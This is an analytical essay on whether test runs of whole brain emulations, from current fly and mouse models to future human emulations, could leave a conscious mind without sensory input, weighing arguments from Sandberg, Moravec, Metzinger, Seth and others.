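# Test runs of brain emulations as unintended sensory deprivation

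## How brain emulations are tested and what input a test run lacks

Whole brain emulation would mean building a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's components and their interactions closely enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has yet done this for a mammal, but researchers have run models of an entire fruit fly brain and of a mouse's whole cortex (the outer sheet of the brain). They work by trial and error: they start a model, look at what it does, stop it, change something and start it again. In many of these runs, the model gets little or none of the input a living brain gets from eyes, ears, skin and gut. If such a model ever supported a mind, some test runs might leave that mind without sensation, possibly without anyone noticing. How seriously developers should take this depends on facts about consciousness, how simulated networks behave without input, and what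 isolation does to a mind.

In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish brain simulations from emulations, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation gives the same outputs as the brain it models, by any internal process, while an emulation gives those outputs because it reproduces the brain's internal causes at a chosen level of biological detail. They give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It could write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent an answer. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none. They call a model "whole brain" when it contains at least 90% of the neurons in the animal's brain, a threshold they set themselves because the field has no agreed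 one.

### From a scan to a running model

Researchers first record the activity of as many of a living animal's neurons as they can, and later use the recordings to set the model's parameters and check the result. Ideally they then image the same brain, but datasets that pair recordings and images of one brain are exceptionally rare. Technicians fix the brain chemically, cut it into sections often just tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. This produces a connectome, a diagram of which neurons connect to which.

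A connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not how strong each synapse is, how long its signal takes or what electrical properties the receiving cell has (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). Modellers have to supply these properties before they can run the connectome as a model. Many use the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a simple model neuron that sums its inputs, leaks charge and spikes when its voltage reaches a threshold. Others divide each cell into hundreds of compartments and compute the voltage in every one.

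The fly brain model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024 is about as simple as such a model can be. Every neuron has the same threshold, time constant and synaptic delay. The strength of each connection is its synapse count multiplied by one global constant, which the team found by trial and error. Excitatory connections are positive and inhibitory ones are negative.

Once every quantity has a value, the computer can run the model. It uses the state of all the neurons at one moment to calculate their state a fraction of a millisecond later, then repeats the calculation from that new state. The time that passes inside the model is called simulated time, and it may pass at a different rate from real time.

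Trial and error is manageable with one constant, but a human emulation would have far more to settle. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) describes some of the choices. Designers must decide how many compartments each neuron gets, which of the brain's dozens of signalling chemicals to include, how many bits to use for each number and how long a time step to take. These choices interact, and nobody can tell beforehand which values are good enough, so designers have to run the model to find out. For example, a time step that is too long makes neurons fire in artificial synchrony. Shortening the step reduces the fault only gradually, while each halving typically doubles the computation. Three candidate values for each of ten settings make 59,049 combinations. Fitting methods don't need to try them all, but each combination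 they do try requires a run.

### Two levels of tests

Validation is the check that a model matches the brain it should reproduce, and Linssen and Koene propose tests for it at two levels.

At the level of network dynamics, testers compare the simulated neurons with recordings from real ones. They look at how often individual cells and groups of cells fire, how the gaps between spikes vary, which cells tend to fire together and whether particular patterns recur. They also measure how the network responds to an outside stimulus and how it behaves without one. Testers combine these measures into an overall score because no single measure captures how well the simulation matches the recordings.

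Tests of cognition and behaviour are more like a neuropsychological assessment. The emulated person finds a way through mazes, names the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour (the Stroop test), compares each item in a sequence with the one several places earlier (the N-back test) and answers questions about personal memories. The testers check whether the emulation performs like the original person, so if the original had dyslexia, the emulation should have it too.

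The two levels of testing need very different amounts of input. A maze requires some equivalent of eyes and hands. A network test needs much less, and a measurement of spontaneous activity needs no stimulus at all, so it can be done in an input-starved run, meaning a test run in which the sensory channels carry nothing or only noise. Developers will presumably do the network tests first, since a model whose neurons fire in lockstep will not be able to solve a maze. The runs with the least input would therefore come when the emulation has no way to complain. Reading its spikes would not help much either, because, as Linssen and Koene note, researchers cannot yet in general decode what spiking activity means. They do suggest giving an initial battery of tests directly after the upload, under defined conditions, but their reason is to get a clean comparison with the original before the new existence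 has had time to change the person.

### Four kinds of test run

A test run is any run of all or part of an emulation to check or adjust the model. Four kinds of test run raise the question of deprivation in different ways.

Modellers often run a brain region alone because they lack the data or the computing power to add the rest. In November 2025, researchers in Japan and at the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, reported a simulation of a whole mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku. According to the Allen Institute's *One of world’s most detailed virtual brain simulations*, the model has almost 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions, and the accompanying animation shows it in a resting state. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, and the 60 million missing from the model include those of the thalamus, which relays most sensory signals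 to the cortex. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the project, told GeekWire that the model also lacks a very detailed representation of sensory input.

Shiu's fly model simulates a whole brain without a body. It has no mouth or legs, so the experimenters activate the sugar-sensing neurons directly and watch whether the activity spreads to the neurons that trigger feeding. The other senses receive no input unless someone supplies it.

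In a restart, the tester resets an emulation to a saved state and runs it again, often with altered parameters. Linssen and Koene recommend something close to this: surrogate models, which are versions that testers can easily run and compare, differing in, for example, time step or number precision. They also describe the same operation in ordinary use, where the operator restores an earlier backup after a disaster in a data centre. Each run then begins with the same memories, so an emulation on its thousandth restart would remember no more of the testing than on its first.

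Testers also pause a run, or advance it a step at a time, to inspect it for faults. The hobby project *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026), for example, advances a simulated fly nervous system in ticks of 20 simulated milliseconds, each made up of 200 steps. At every tick, the program reads its sensors, steps the brain and sends out commands. One tick takes about 85 milliseconds of real time on the computer's main processor and about 14 on its graphics card, so the fly runs at roughly a quarter of natural speed on the first and nearly one and a half times natural speed on the second. Its neurons go through the same 20 simulated milliseconds per tick in both cases.

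Pausing an emulation cuts off all input, but it differs from sensory deprivation because the computer calculates no change of state. The numbers stay in memory, no neuron leaks charge or spikes, and simulated time stands still. When the run resumes, the next state follows from the last one as it would have without the interruption. In a run with low input, the neurons keep updating thousands of times per simulated second, and the model does whatever a brain does without stimulation, to the extent that it is accurate.

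If experience depends on changes of state, an emulation experiences nothing during a pause, and a week's pause is no longer for it than a second's. Every digital run consists of jumps from one state to the next, and Linssen and Koene point out that the state is typically well defined only before and after each jump. A pause only increases the real time between one state and the next.

How long a test lasts for an emulation depends on how fast the emulation runs. The supercomputer Fugaku needed up to 32 seconds to compute one second of mouse cortex activity, so at that rate an hour of computing covers less than two minutes of simulated time. At a hundred times natural speed, which Linssen and Koene would regard as a matter of having enough computing power, a test left running over a weekend would last more than half a year for the emulation.

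### What can be missing from a run

Sensory signals come from the eyes, ears and skin, and from the organs that register limb position and the state of the gut. A model can contain a perfect copy of every sensory pathway and still receive no input if no one connects those pathways to a camera or a virtual world. The most complete remedy is a closed loop, in which the emulation's output moves a body and so changes its next input. Film played into the visual system would also be input, but the emulation's actions would not affect it.

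When a modeller simulates only part of the brain, that part loses the signals it would have received from the rest. A patch of cortex gets most of its input from elsewhere in the brain rather than from the sense organs, so a region run alone can lose far more input than a blindfold and earplugs would remove. Modellers commonly compensate with background drive, which consists of artificial random spikes that stand in for signals from the absent regions. These spikes keep the neurons active but carry no information, so neural activity alone does not show whether a mind that depended on those neurons would be deprived of sensation.

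The body also acts on the brain chemically. Hormones arrive through the blood, and inside the brain neuromodulators such as dopamine change how readily whole populations of neurons respond. Zanichelli and colleagues list hormones and neuropeptides, along with light and sound, among the things an embodied model would have to encode, and they find that current models still largely omit neuromodulation. A brain without these signals lacks part of what makes a living animal hungry, alert or sleepy, which is different from lacking sight or hearing. Nobody knows what that would be like, or whether it would be like anything.

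### When missing input would be a harm

Sensory deprivation is a marked reduction in the sensory signals reaching a mind, whether or not the reduction harms that mind. A test run with very little sensory input harms someone only if someone is conscious during the run and the state they are in is bad for them.

Whether an emulation is conscious and whether it minds the lack of input are separate questions. A patient under deep general anaesthesia feels nothing of the operating theatre and is no worse off for it, because they have no experience that could be bad. People who float in a dark, quiet tank of warm salt water are fully conscious, and many of them enjoy it. Evidence on one question therefore does not settle the other. Electrical activity typical of wakefulness would bear on whether an emulation is conscious, but would leave open whether it minds. Studies of people in isolation can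 show only how bad the state is, because their subjects are already known to be conscious.

One omission can also keep another from mattering. An emulation that lacks the chemicals that keep a brain awake may never become conscious, in which case its missing eyes do not matter. Adding those chemicals to make the emulation more accurate also makes the lack of eyes a concern.

### Where the field stands

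Zanichelli and colleagues found large advances since 2008, but large gaps remain. No one has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once with single-neuron resolution. The closest attempts cover about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and roughly half the nervous system in the roundworm *C. elegans*, usually too slowly to catch individual spikes. Complete synapse-level wiring diagrams exist only for small animals. In the mouse, the largest densely reconstructed piece in their survey is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. In a similar volume of human cortex, proofreaders had fully checked 104 of some 16,000 neurons. Teams have run simulations approaching the human brain in size, but they used simplified neurons, and the runs established only that the hardware can handle the scale, not that the model resembles any person's brain.

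Connecting a brain model to a body and an interactive environment is not yet standard practice, so brain models normally run without a body or the sensory input it would provide.

Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, set out to give a simulated fly brain a body. In March 2026 it showed a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, walks on and eats, with the simulated brain helping to steer it. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the brain as mainly Shiu's model, with about 140,000 neurons, and the body as a published mechanical model of a fly with 87 joints. Events in the virtual world activate the matching sensory neurons, and the brain model responds. A few descending neurons, which carry commands from brain to body, then adjust controllers that were separately trained to walk like a fly. The body moves for 15 milliseconds,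 and the resulting sensory input goes back to the brain model.

This loop is closed but limited. The simulated fly has taste, touch at the antennae and a form of vision that Eon calls somewhat "decorative" because it hardly affects behaviour. The model uses only a handful of descending neurons, while a real fly has over 1,000, and the engineers chose by hand how strongly the brain's signals act on the body. Learning, hormonal changes and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. Futurism had quoted Eon's co-founder, Alex Wissner-Gross, calling the result "a copy of a biological brain". Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, conceded in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that it is not a full copy of a fly.

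Other researchers doubt that the fly's wiring contributed much to the behavior of Eon's virtual fly. Bing Wen Brunton and her team at the University of Washington joined a simulated roundworm connectome to a virtual fly body, trained the combination with deep reinforcement learning, and got it to walk. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus told The Transmitter that any random network might manage the same when connected in Eon's way, and that Eon had not published enough for anyone to judge whether its model does better. Eon had still not released the code that joins brain to body when The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* appeared in March. A convincing walk is therefore weak evidence against sensory deprivation, because the body can behave like a fly while the brain model receives very little of the input a real fly receives.

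Modellers got better data in September 2026, when Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, announced the complete wiring diagram of a male fruit fly's central nervous system. With over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections, it is the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. It includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of the spinal cord, so modellers can follow a signal from the senses to the neurons that drive the muscles.

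The map is free to download, and hobbyists quickly began using it. Webb (2026), in *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, points to hundreds of demonstrations, including a fly that lives on a computer desktop and one that plays Super Mario 64. Mineault examined those whose code he could find and concluded that most do not show a full loop from sensation to movement. For instance, the fly that plays the rhythm game Beat Saber is overtrained on one track and makes little use of what it sees. ilsoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* reports that, in a version that plays the shooting game Doom, the developers themselves designed the link between particular cells and the game's commands. Two dopamine cells signal damage to the player, in the hope that the network will learn from it. *Fly Rig Anatomy* goes further than most because motion sensors on its small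 walking machine feed back into the fly's senses of balance and leg position. Mineault denies that any of these flies is conscious, and Webb thinks sentience is unlikely, though he admits to some moral queasiness.

The models differ a good deal in what they lack:

| Model | Sensory signals | Missing nervous tissue | Chemical signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku (2025) | No very detailed input | About 60 of 70 million brain neurons | No neuromodulators |
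| Shiu's fly brain (2024) | Only what the experimenter switches on | Nerve cord | Largely absent |
| Eon's fly (March 2026) | Taste, antennal touch, vision with little effect | Nerve cord | Largely absent |
| *Fly Rig Anatomy* (September 2026) | Webcam vision, balance, leg position | None of the central nervous system | Absent from the simple neuron model it borrows from Shiu |

Researchers plan to map and emulate larger brains next. Januszewski and Jain expect a fully proofread map of the zebrafish brain and a map of part of the mouse brain, while the human brain, with its 86 billion neurons, cannot yet be modelled. Eon said in March 2026 that it planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years, and Wissner-Gross has written that the step from fly to mouse is one "of scale, not of kind". Arkhipov, who already has a simulation of the mouse cortex running, was more cautious. He told GeekWire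 that a simulation can run on a supercomputer and still be incomplete or wrong, and that making it realistic would take far more experimental data and model building.

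## The case that test runs could deprive a conscious mind

The worry about test runs combines four premises:

1. A faithful emulation may have the mental properties of the brain it copies, including consciousness.
2. Developers will run early versions with little or no sensory input.
3. A conscious brain of that kind suffers when it gets no input.
4. The testers may not notice, and so may have no reason to stop the run or change it.

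All four have to be true of the same run. The crudest models get the least input, but they are also the least likely to support a mind. A very accurate emulation might well support one, but developers may have given it a body by then. The case therefore depends on an intermediate stage, when the model is already good enough to be conscious and developers still run it without senses.

### Why an emulation might have a mind

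Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, use the term "mind emulation" for a brain emulation detailed and correct enough to have the experiences of a mind. Mind emulation is possible only if different physical systems, such as neurons and computer chips, can have the same mental states, an assumption philosophers call multiple realizability. Sandberg and Bostrom don't argue for this assumption. They suggest that enough apparent success with emulation would be persuasive evidence for it, and otherwise they leave consciousness aside.

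Six years later, Sandberg, a philosopher and computational neuroscientist then at Oxford, returned to the question in *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), which proposes a principle of analogy for virtual animals. According to Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, he concludes that an emulation "should be treated as the corresponding animal system absent countervailing evidence". He put the idea more broadly in a talk covered in io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, saying that it might be best to assume that any emulated system could have the same mental processes as its original.

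In an interview for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg said that people will probably not agree on whether software can suffer and that there is no easy way to prove it either way, so he prefers to err on the side of caution. He also pointed out that we have no experience of being anything but flesh and blood, so never having come across suffering software is weak evidence that software can't suffer.

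This rule for acting under uncertainty shifts the burden of proof onto anyone who wants to treat an emulation as a mere program, though adopting it doesn't make the emulation any more likely to be conscious. The rule is quite demanding for runs with little or no sensory input. Before cutting a mouse emulation off from every sense for an hour of simulated time, researchers would have to ask whether an ethics committee would let them do the same to a living mouse.

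### Why developers might run it without senses

Sandberg and Bostrom list a simulated body and a simulated environment among the requirements for a finished whole brain emulation, and they set two standards for each, adequate and convincing. An adequate body gives the emulation enough of the right information to function and act. An adequate environment gives it enough input to become active and to let testers evaluate it. The emulation could hardly tell a convincing body or environment from the real thing.

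Sandberg and Bostrom ask only for an adequate body for early emulations, and they think a game engine or a virtual world such as Second Life might do for testing and development, even if it offers only sight and sound. They acknowledge that a human might adapt to a merely adequate environment but would probably find it "confining or lacking in sensory stimulation". They think developers might need a convincing environment only when they have to protect the mental health of emulated people or other mammals over a long period. The workshop behind their roadmap deliberately left ethics out, so they do not say when developers would have to provide that protection.

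Sandberg and Bostrom's success criteria allow for this intermediate stage. To count as a "functional brain emulation", a model only has to produce basic activity typical of the species, such as the patterns of deep sleep or wakefulness. The species' full range of behaviour is required only at the next level. Developers could therefore produce a waking pattern of activity, and count it as a success, before the model had ever controlled a body. They also consider most of the necessary technologies independent of one another, so the brain model might well be ready before the body.

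A shortage of computing power would be a weak reason to leave the senses out of a human emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a convincing environment for all the senses would take several hundred trillion calculations per second. A model of the human brain with simple spiking neurons would take about a million trillion, so the environment would add less than a thousandth to the total. The proportional saving would be larger for a mouse. Its brain has about a thousandth as many synapses as a human's, so an environment of the same quality could need nearly as much computing as the brain itself, although a simpler environment would presumably be enough. These figures leave out the work of connecting the senses correctly, which may be the harder part.

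In their 2025 report, Zanichelli and colleagues give developers a different reason to add a body, which is to test the model. Besides checking a model against recordings of neural activity, researchers can embody it in a simulated or robotic environment and compare its movements with the original animal's behaviour. Any mismatch points to a gap in the model. The body then serves as test equipment, which developers can disconnect when they are testing something else. Zanichelli and colleagues explicitly exclude ethics and consciousness, so they do not consider what disconnection might be like for the emulation.

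### What missing input might do to it

The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early argument that a human mind in a computer could not do without a body. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) imagines a person who gives up their physical body in stages. The person first wears a harness that supplies every sensation from a distant robot or a simulated world, then connects their nerves directly to the electronics and discards the body, and finally replaces the brain with electronic parts bit by bit. Moravec says the result is "not quite" a mind without a body. The electronics have supplied a consistent set of sensations at every stage, so the person has never been without the illusion of having a body.

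He thinks losing this illusion would be dangerous. After twelve hours in a dark, silent tank of body-temperature salt water, he writes, a person begins to hallucinate. In his view, the mind behaves somewhat like a television tuned to a channel that doesn't exist. The mind turns up the amplification in search of a signal and becomes less and less selective about the theories it uses to make sense of the noise. He therefore calls a simulated body the "life support" that keeps a human mind sane.

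This mechanism is plausible, but Moravec offers little evidence for it. He cites no source for the twelve hours, and hallucinating is not the same as suffering. Experiments on people in isolation are a better guide to how bad the state becomes and how soon. The mechanism also requires a brain that can adjust its own sensitivity. In Shiu's fly model, the neurons' thresholds and connection strengths are fixed, so its sensitivity cannot increase. An emulation that reproduced the way living neurons and synapses adapt might behave as Moravec describes, so this risk would grow as the models improved.

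Moravec does not think every mind needs a body. A chess program uses a compact mathematical description of the board, with no information about wooden pieces or a staring opponent, and he sees nothing missing from it. Whether a mind is deprived depends on what it is built to receive. An emulation copies a brain that developed inside a body, so it would include the circuits that handle a body's signals.

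Moravec considers removing those circuits. An uploaded person could replace the simulated body, and the parts of the mind that interpret sense data, with simpler programs that had roughly the same effect on consciousness. He thinks that if the person also replaced the inner mental processes, the result would no longer be human. Developers checking a copy of a particular brain can't make these replacements, because the altered model would no longer match the original.

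The reporter for io9 makes the related claim that an emulated brain could not function properly without a body and an environment. This supports the third premise if it means that the mind would be confused or distressed, but not if it means that the brain would never become conscious, because then nobody would be there to suffer.

### Why nobody might notice

An emulation without a body cannot struggle, cry out or stop eating, as an animal in distress may. In the talk that io9 reported, Sandberg warned that emulations might have lives not worth experiencing or be unable to express their wishes. The motor neurons might still produce the signals for a cry, but someone would have to look for them, and the people testing an early model would mostly be looking at firing rates and correlations.

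Researchers might also notice an emulation's distress but mistake it for a fault. Ars Technica asked Sandberg what would suggest that an animal emulation was not conscious. He said a simple case would be internal electrical activity unlike the real animal's. He added that the equivalent of an epileptic seizure would also suggest there was probably no consciousness, though the model would then be getting closer to something worrying.

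Testers validate a network by comparing its activity with recordings, and they treat any difference as an error. But the recordings usually come from an animal with working senses. If a lack of input makes an accurate emulation behave abnormally, it will fail the comparison, and the testers may conclude both that the model is wrong and that it is not conscious. They might then adjust the parameters until the activity looks normal, which could end any distress or only remove the sign of it.

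Researchers could reduce the risk of mistaking the effects of missing input for a wiring error by comparing the emulation with an animal that lacks the same senses. They could also connect some input and see whether the abnormal activity stops. If it does, missing input was a likely cause, because a wiring error would probably keep causing abnormal activity.

Sandberg told Live Science that settling whether software can suffer may require a human emulation, which people could ask directly. But the 2008 roadmap puts human emulations last, after those of worms, snails or insects, then small mammals, then large mammals. Most of the testing would therefore be over before any emulation could answer. Even then, it could not report on any run that a restart had wiped from its memory.

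Researchers may also have reasons not to look for distress. Sandberg has pointed out that institutions find it easier to regard simulations as morally irrelevant, since this saves work and avoids conflict, and that people who have classified something this way become motivated not to reclassify it. *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022) argues that the vulnerability of emulated minds depends more on institutional design than on individual ethics. That seems right for test runs, because a conscientious tester can do little about distress they cannot recognise, whereas a laboratory can decide in advance which runs will have sensory input and who will check them.

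The fourth premise, that distress would be hard to notice, makes being wrong about the other three more serious, because a mistake could persist through thousands of runs. It is not evidence that any distress exists, since a run without a conscious mind would also produce no complaints.

### What to do with flawed versions

Part of Sandberg's concern about early emulations, he told Live Science, is that initial brain scans might be flawed and might lead to brain-damaged emulations that we have a duty to look after. In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom give an example of a serious flaw. They think an emulation whose synapses could not change would probably be a severely confused mind, unable to form new long-term memories. A team that got a network with fixed synapses working before adding learning would pass through this stage.

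Sandberg argues that if it would be wrong to take a human in the same condition off life support, it would be wrong to shut down the emulation. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, quotes his worry that developers might end up with many emulation "patients" who use significant resources and do nothing to refine the technology. Trial and error makes the problem much bigger. With ten settings and three values for each, a fitting method that tried one combination in a hundred would still produce about 590 candidates for lifelong care.

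He leaves open whether developers may store such emulations while they try to make a better one. Storage is attractive because an emulation that isn't running presumably feels nothing, and its developers can change their minds later. He also suggests that emulations can have "partial deaths", in which a backup survives and only the memories since the last save are lost, and that these seem less bad than ordinary death. But neither storage nor a backup relieves an emulation's distress while the test is still running.

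A deprived emulation may also be an undamaged copy, which makes its problem easier to solve than brain damage. Its developers would need only to supply enough varied input. Sandberg has suggested that worlds like Second Life might be too boring for emulated minds. His virtual painkillers would not help, because they work by leaving signals out and the emulation already has too few.

### Metzinger's moratorium

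The philosopher Thomas Metzinger would prefer that such runs never begin. In 2003 he compared the first conscious machines to human infants whom researchers had engineered to have cognitive and emotional deficits so they could study the infants' development. He expected any ethics committee to reject such a project. He argued that the machines might have similar deficits and might experience them, but would have no representative on any committee.

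In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), Metzinger called for a global ban, initially until 2050, on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks producing it. He fears a second "explosion of negative phenomenology", a vast increase in bad experiences like the one that began when animals evolved the capacity to suffer. His concern covers all artificial suffering, which would include an emulation's distress at having no senses.

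Metzinger gives four conditions that a system must meet to suffer. It must be conscious. It must have a model of itself, so that it experiences its states as its own. Some of those states must feel bad. It must also be unable to recognize these states as products of its own processing, so that it experiences a pain simply as pain. He argues that if engineers could reliably prevent any one of these conditions, the system would not suffer.

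That offers some hope for machines that engineers design from scratch, but much less for emulations, because their developers are trying to copy a brain that meets all four conditions. An emulated person who could not feel bad would be a poor copy of almost anyone. Developers could perhaps keep the emulation unconscious during some tests, but they could not leave out its capacity for consciousness and still claim to have emulated the person.

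Sandberg does not want to stop the experiments. He told Live Science that reasoning alone will not settle whether software can suffer, and concluded, "We have to build these systems." Metzinger wants researchers to develop a theory of suffering first, although he accepts that this is very difficult and that someone could misuse the results. Studies of living brains could narrow the question considerably before anyone runs a mammalian emulation. But they cannot show whether a computer that copies a brain has the same experiences, and Sandberg seems to be right that researchers will have to build something to test the theory on that point.

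### Would the same caution cover every neural simulation?

An obvious objection is that this kind of caution has no natural limit. Every simulation of neurons resembles a brain in some respect, so a student who closes a laptop running one might be wronging someone. Sandberg was turning off his office computer one evening when he realised that he was also deleting a neural network, and wondered whether he was killing something. He decided that the network was simpler than the chemistry of the bacteria he was stepping on, but that a sufficiently complex network might be worth caring about.

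His principle of analogy already allows for different levels of protection. Ars Technica notes that even the strictest laboratory standards place few restrictions on what researchers may do to invertebrates, so an emulated worm or insect would get little protection and an emulated mouse much more. Evidence about a particular model could then raise or lower its level of protection. The objection is stronger against Metzinger, who does not list the kinds of research his ban would cover. A laboratory running a fly model could not tell from his proposal whether it had to stop.

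A scale still needs a sensible measure, and neuron count is a bad one. In 2005, Eugene Izhikevich simulated 100 billion neurons, more than a human brain contains, though one second of activity took 50 days to compute. As Sandberg and Bostrom explain, he could simulate so many because the program generated connections whenever it needed them instead of storing them, which makes the model ill-suited to emulating a brain. The model's size is therefore almost no evidence about whether it could suffer.

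CyberChild, Rodney Cotterill's simulated infant, had only 21 neurons in each brain region, but its many regions formed a fairly complex network. Sandberg singled it out as a worry in an opinion piece for *New Scientist*. Spaun, a model from the University of Waterloo, has 2.5 million neurons and can perform nontrivial tasks. Sandberg still considers CyberChild in a sense more meaningful as an organism, because Spaun is a problem-solver with almost no body.

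CyberChild represents a baby but has far fewer neurons than a fly, so it is hard to say which animal researchers should treat it like. A better measure is how much of a real brain's internal workings the model reproduces, which also separates an emulation from a simulation. By that measure CyberChild gives little cause for concern, because so few neurons can reproduce very little of what happens in an infant's brain, however lifelike the behaviour. A faithful mouse emulation would give much more cause for concern, even if all it ever did was produce spikes on a screen.

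Sandberg's comparison with laboratory animals is of little help in deciding how to treat a run of a single brain region, because the living counterpart would be a piece of brain cut off from the rest.

Researchers can also require more evidence of consciousness for more burdensome precautions. A little evidence is enough to justify recording the input in each run, or connecting a simple virtual world when one is available. Keeping hundreds of flawed versions indefinitely, or halting the research until 2050, would require far more.

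## The case that test runs harm no one

The case for worry depends on all four premises, so a sceptic has to refute only one. Most sceptics deny that anyone is conscious during a test run. Others might accept that someone is conscious but deny that the run is bad for them, since a mind may not miss what it never had and an almost empty experience need not be unpleasant.

### Present models may be too simple

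In September 2026, hobbyists were connecting the new fly connectome to video games, and a Reddit user suggested that they were torturing the virtual fly. Mineault replied that nobody has uploaded a fly, that virtual fly brains are not conscious, and that there is no fly "Torment Nexus", a joking name for the kind of invention science-fiction writers warn against.

He explains that simulating a neuron from its physics would take the synaptic and electrical properties missing from a connectome, as well as the full shape of the neuron's branches and the concentrations of dozens of kinds of ion channel, the pores that let charged particles in and out. Most models built from connectomes include neither the branch shapes nor the channel concentrations. A model using only wiring can still reproduce much of what a fly's brain does, because fly brains are much alike and their wiring largely determines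 it. Learning determines much more of what the mammalian cortex does, so a mouse model this crude would presumably be further from a real mouse than Shiu's model is from a real fly.

These gaps show that the models are not faithful copies. They rule out consciousness only if it requires something the models leave out, and researchers disagree about what it requires. Mineault is still probably right about these flies. Scientists have not settled whether a living fly feels anything, and a program whose simulated neurons are all identical and are linked to a game by hand is much less likely to.

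Webb makes nearly the same estimate but reacts differently. He thinks sentience, by which he means the capacity to feel and experience, comes in degrees, with ants only just above rocks. He considers the fly connectome unlikely to be sentient, but he believes the pattern of neurons captures something essential about the fly, much as the pattern of bricks is part of what makes a wall. He is uneasy because the connectome comes from a living animal and because he sees a small chance that sentient software will one day descend from it.

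Webb accepts the experiments. Scientists have bred and etherised many millions of real fruit flies, and he considers the simulated ones an easy trade-off. But the lack of respect bothers him. If people don't take a fly's connectome seriously, he asks, what will they do with a cat's or a human baby's? The same worry applies to test runs, because a laboratory that has always run fly brains without senses may well keep the habit when it moves to mice.

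By then Mineault's argument would no longer apply. Each detail developers add to a model removes a reason to think it too simple, and a faithful mammal emulation would by definition include whatever the brain needs to behave normally.

### Computation may not be enough

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, criticises computational functionalism in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026). Computational functionalism is the assumption that running the right computation, on any machine, is enough for consciousness. His objections would apply to much better models too.

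Engineers separate software from hardware so that one program can run on many machines. Seth sees no such separation in the brain, where a neuron's signalling depends on the chemistry that keeps the cell alive. He cites Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels, who found that some neurons apparently fire to clear waste products of their own metabolism. An electronic part that did everything such a neuron does would need a metabolism too.

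Seth uses this finding against a well-known thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with electronic parts that behave identically. The person's behaviour never changes, and it would be strange if their experience faded without their noticing, so the finished electronic brain should also be conscious. Seth replies that nobody could make the parts. That is a good objection to perfect replacement, but emulation may not require perfection. A modeller could add the build-up of waste to the program as another variable and have it trigger a spike at the right moment.

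Seth also argues that digital computation has the wrong relation to time for consciousness. Only the order of the steps matters, so a million years could pass between two steps without changing the computation. Living cells, however, have to resist decay continuously, and experience seems to flow. This independence from timing would keep an emulation from noticing a pause, but if Seth is right, it is also a reason to doubt that the emulation notices anything while running.

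Seth also proposes that consciousness probably depends on life. On his account, the brain perceives by predicting the causes of its sensory signals and correcting the predictions that fail. It does the same with signals from inside the body, and emotions are its perception of how well or badly the body is doing. These processes help keep an organism alive, whereas a program has no life to maintain. Seth admits that he has no conclusive argument for this view.

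He adds that a simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet, and that a simulated brain will be conscious only if consciousness is itself a computation. He sees "something of a contradiction" in people hoping to upload themselves into very detailed models, because needing so much biological detail suggests that more than computation matters. That doesn't quite follow, since developers may need the details of ion channels only to find out which computation the neurons perform.

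*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) replies to the comparison with rain. Kanai and Ma agree that a machine is not conscious merely because an observer can interpret its states as those of a brain. They require the states to be real divisions within the machine that affect one another as they do in the brain, including when someone interferes with them. If consciousness consists in that kind of organisation, a machine organised that way is conscious, even if people call it a simulation. Kanai and Ma do not claim that any present computer qualifies, and they accept that simulation may fail if consciousness depends on chemistry or electromagnetic fields. They argue that a sceptic must say which relevant structure is missing.

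According to integrated information theory, a system is conscious to the degree that its parts affect one another as a single whole, a quantity written as Φ (phi). Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, concluded that a digital computer running a faithful simulation of a human brain would experience next to nothing. The reason, according to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), is that a conventional computer probably breaks down into many small parts with no meaningful causal structure, whichever program it runs.

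Critics dispute the claim that conventional computers cannot be conscious. Murray Shanahan's *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) uses the gradual replacement of neurons to argue against it. The philosopher David Chalmers has asked why conventional computers could not be conscious on the theory's own terms. As *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) explains the puzzle, researchers applying the theory must look for the highest Φ across every subsystem and level of description, so it is unclear why they should find none in a running program.

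Even if the theory is right, it rules out harm to an emulation only while the emulation runs on hardware that cannot support consciousness. *What we are is more than what we do* accepts that a silicon brain with a causal structure very like a natural brain's would be conscious as we are. Engineers are developing neuromorphic hardware, which imitates the workings of neurons more closely than ordinary processors do. If a laboratory moved its mouse emulation to hardware whose physical connections matched the brain's, the theory could imply that there was now a mind where there had been none, even though the recorded spikes might be identical. Low activity in the network would not rule out a mind either, because inactive elements also count towards Φ.

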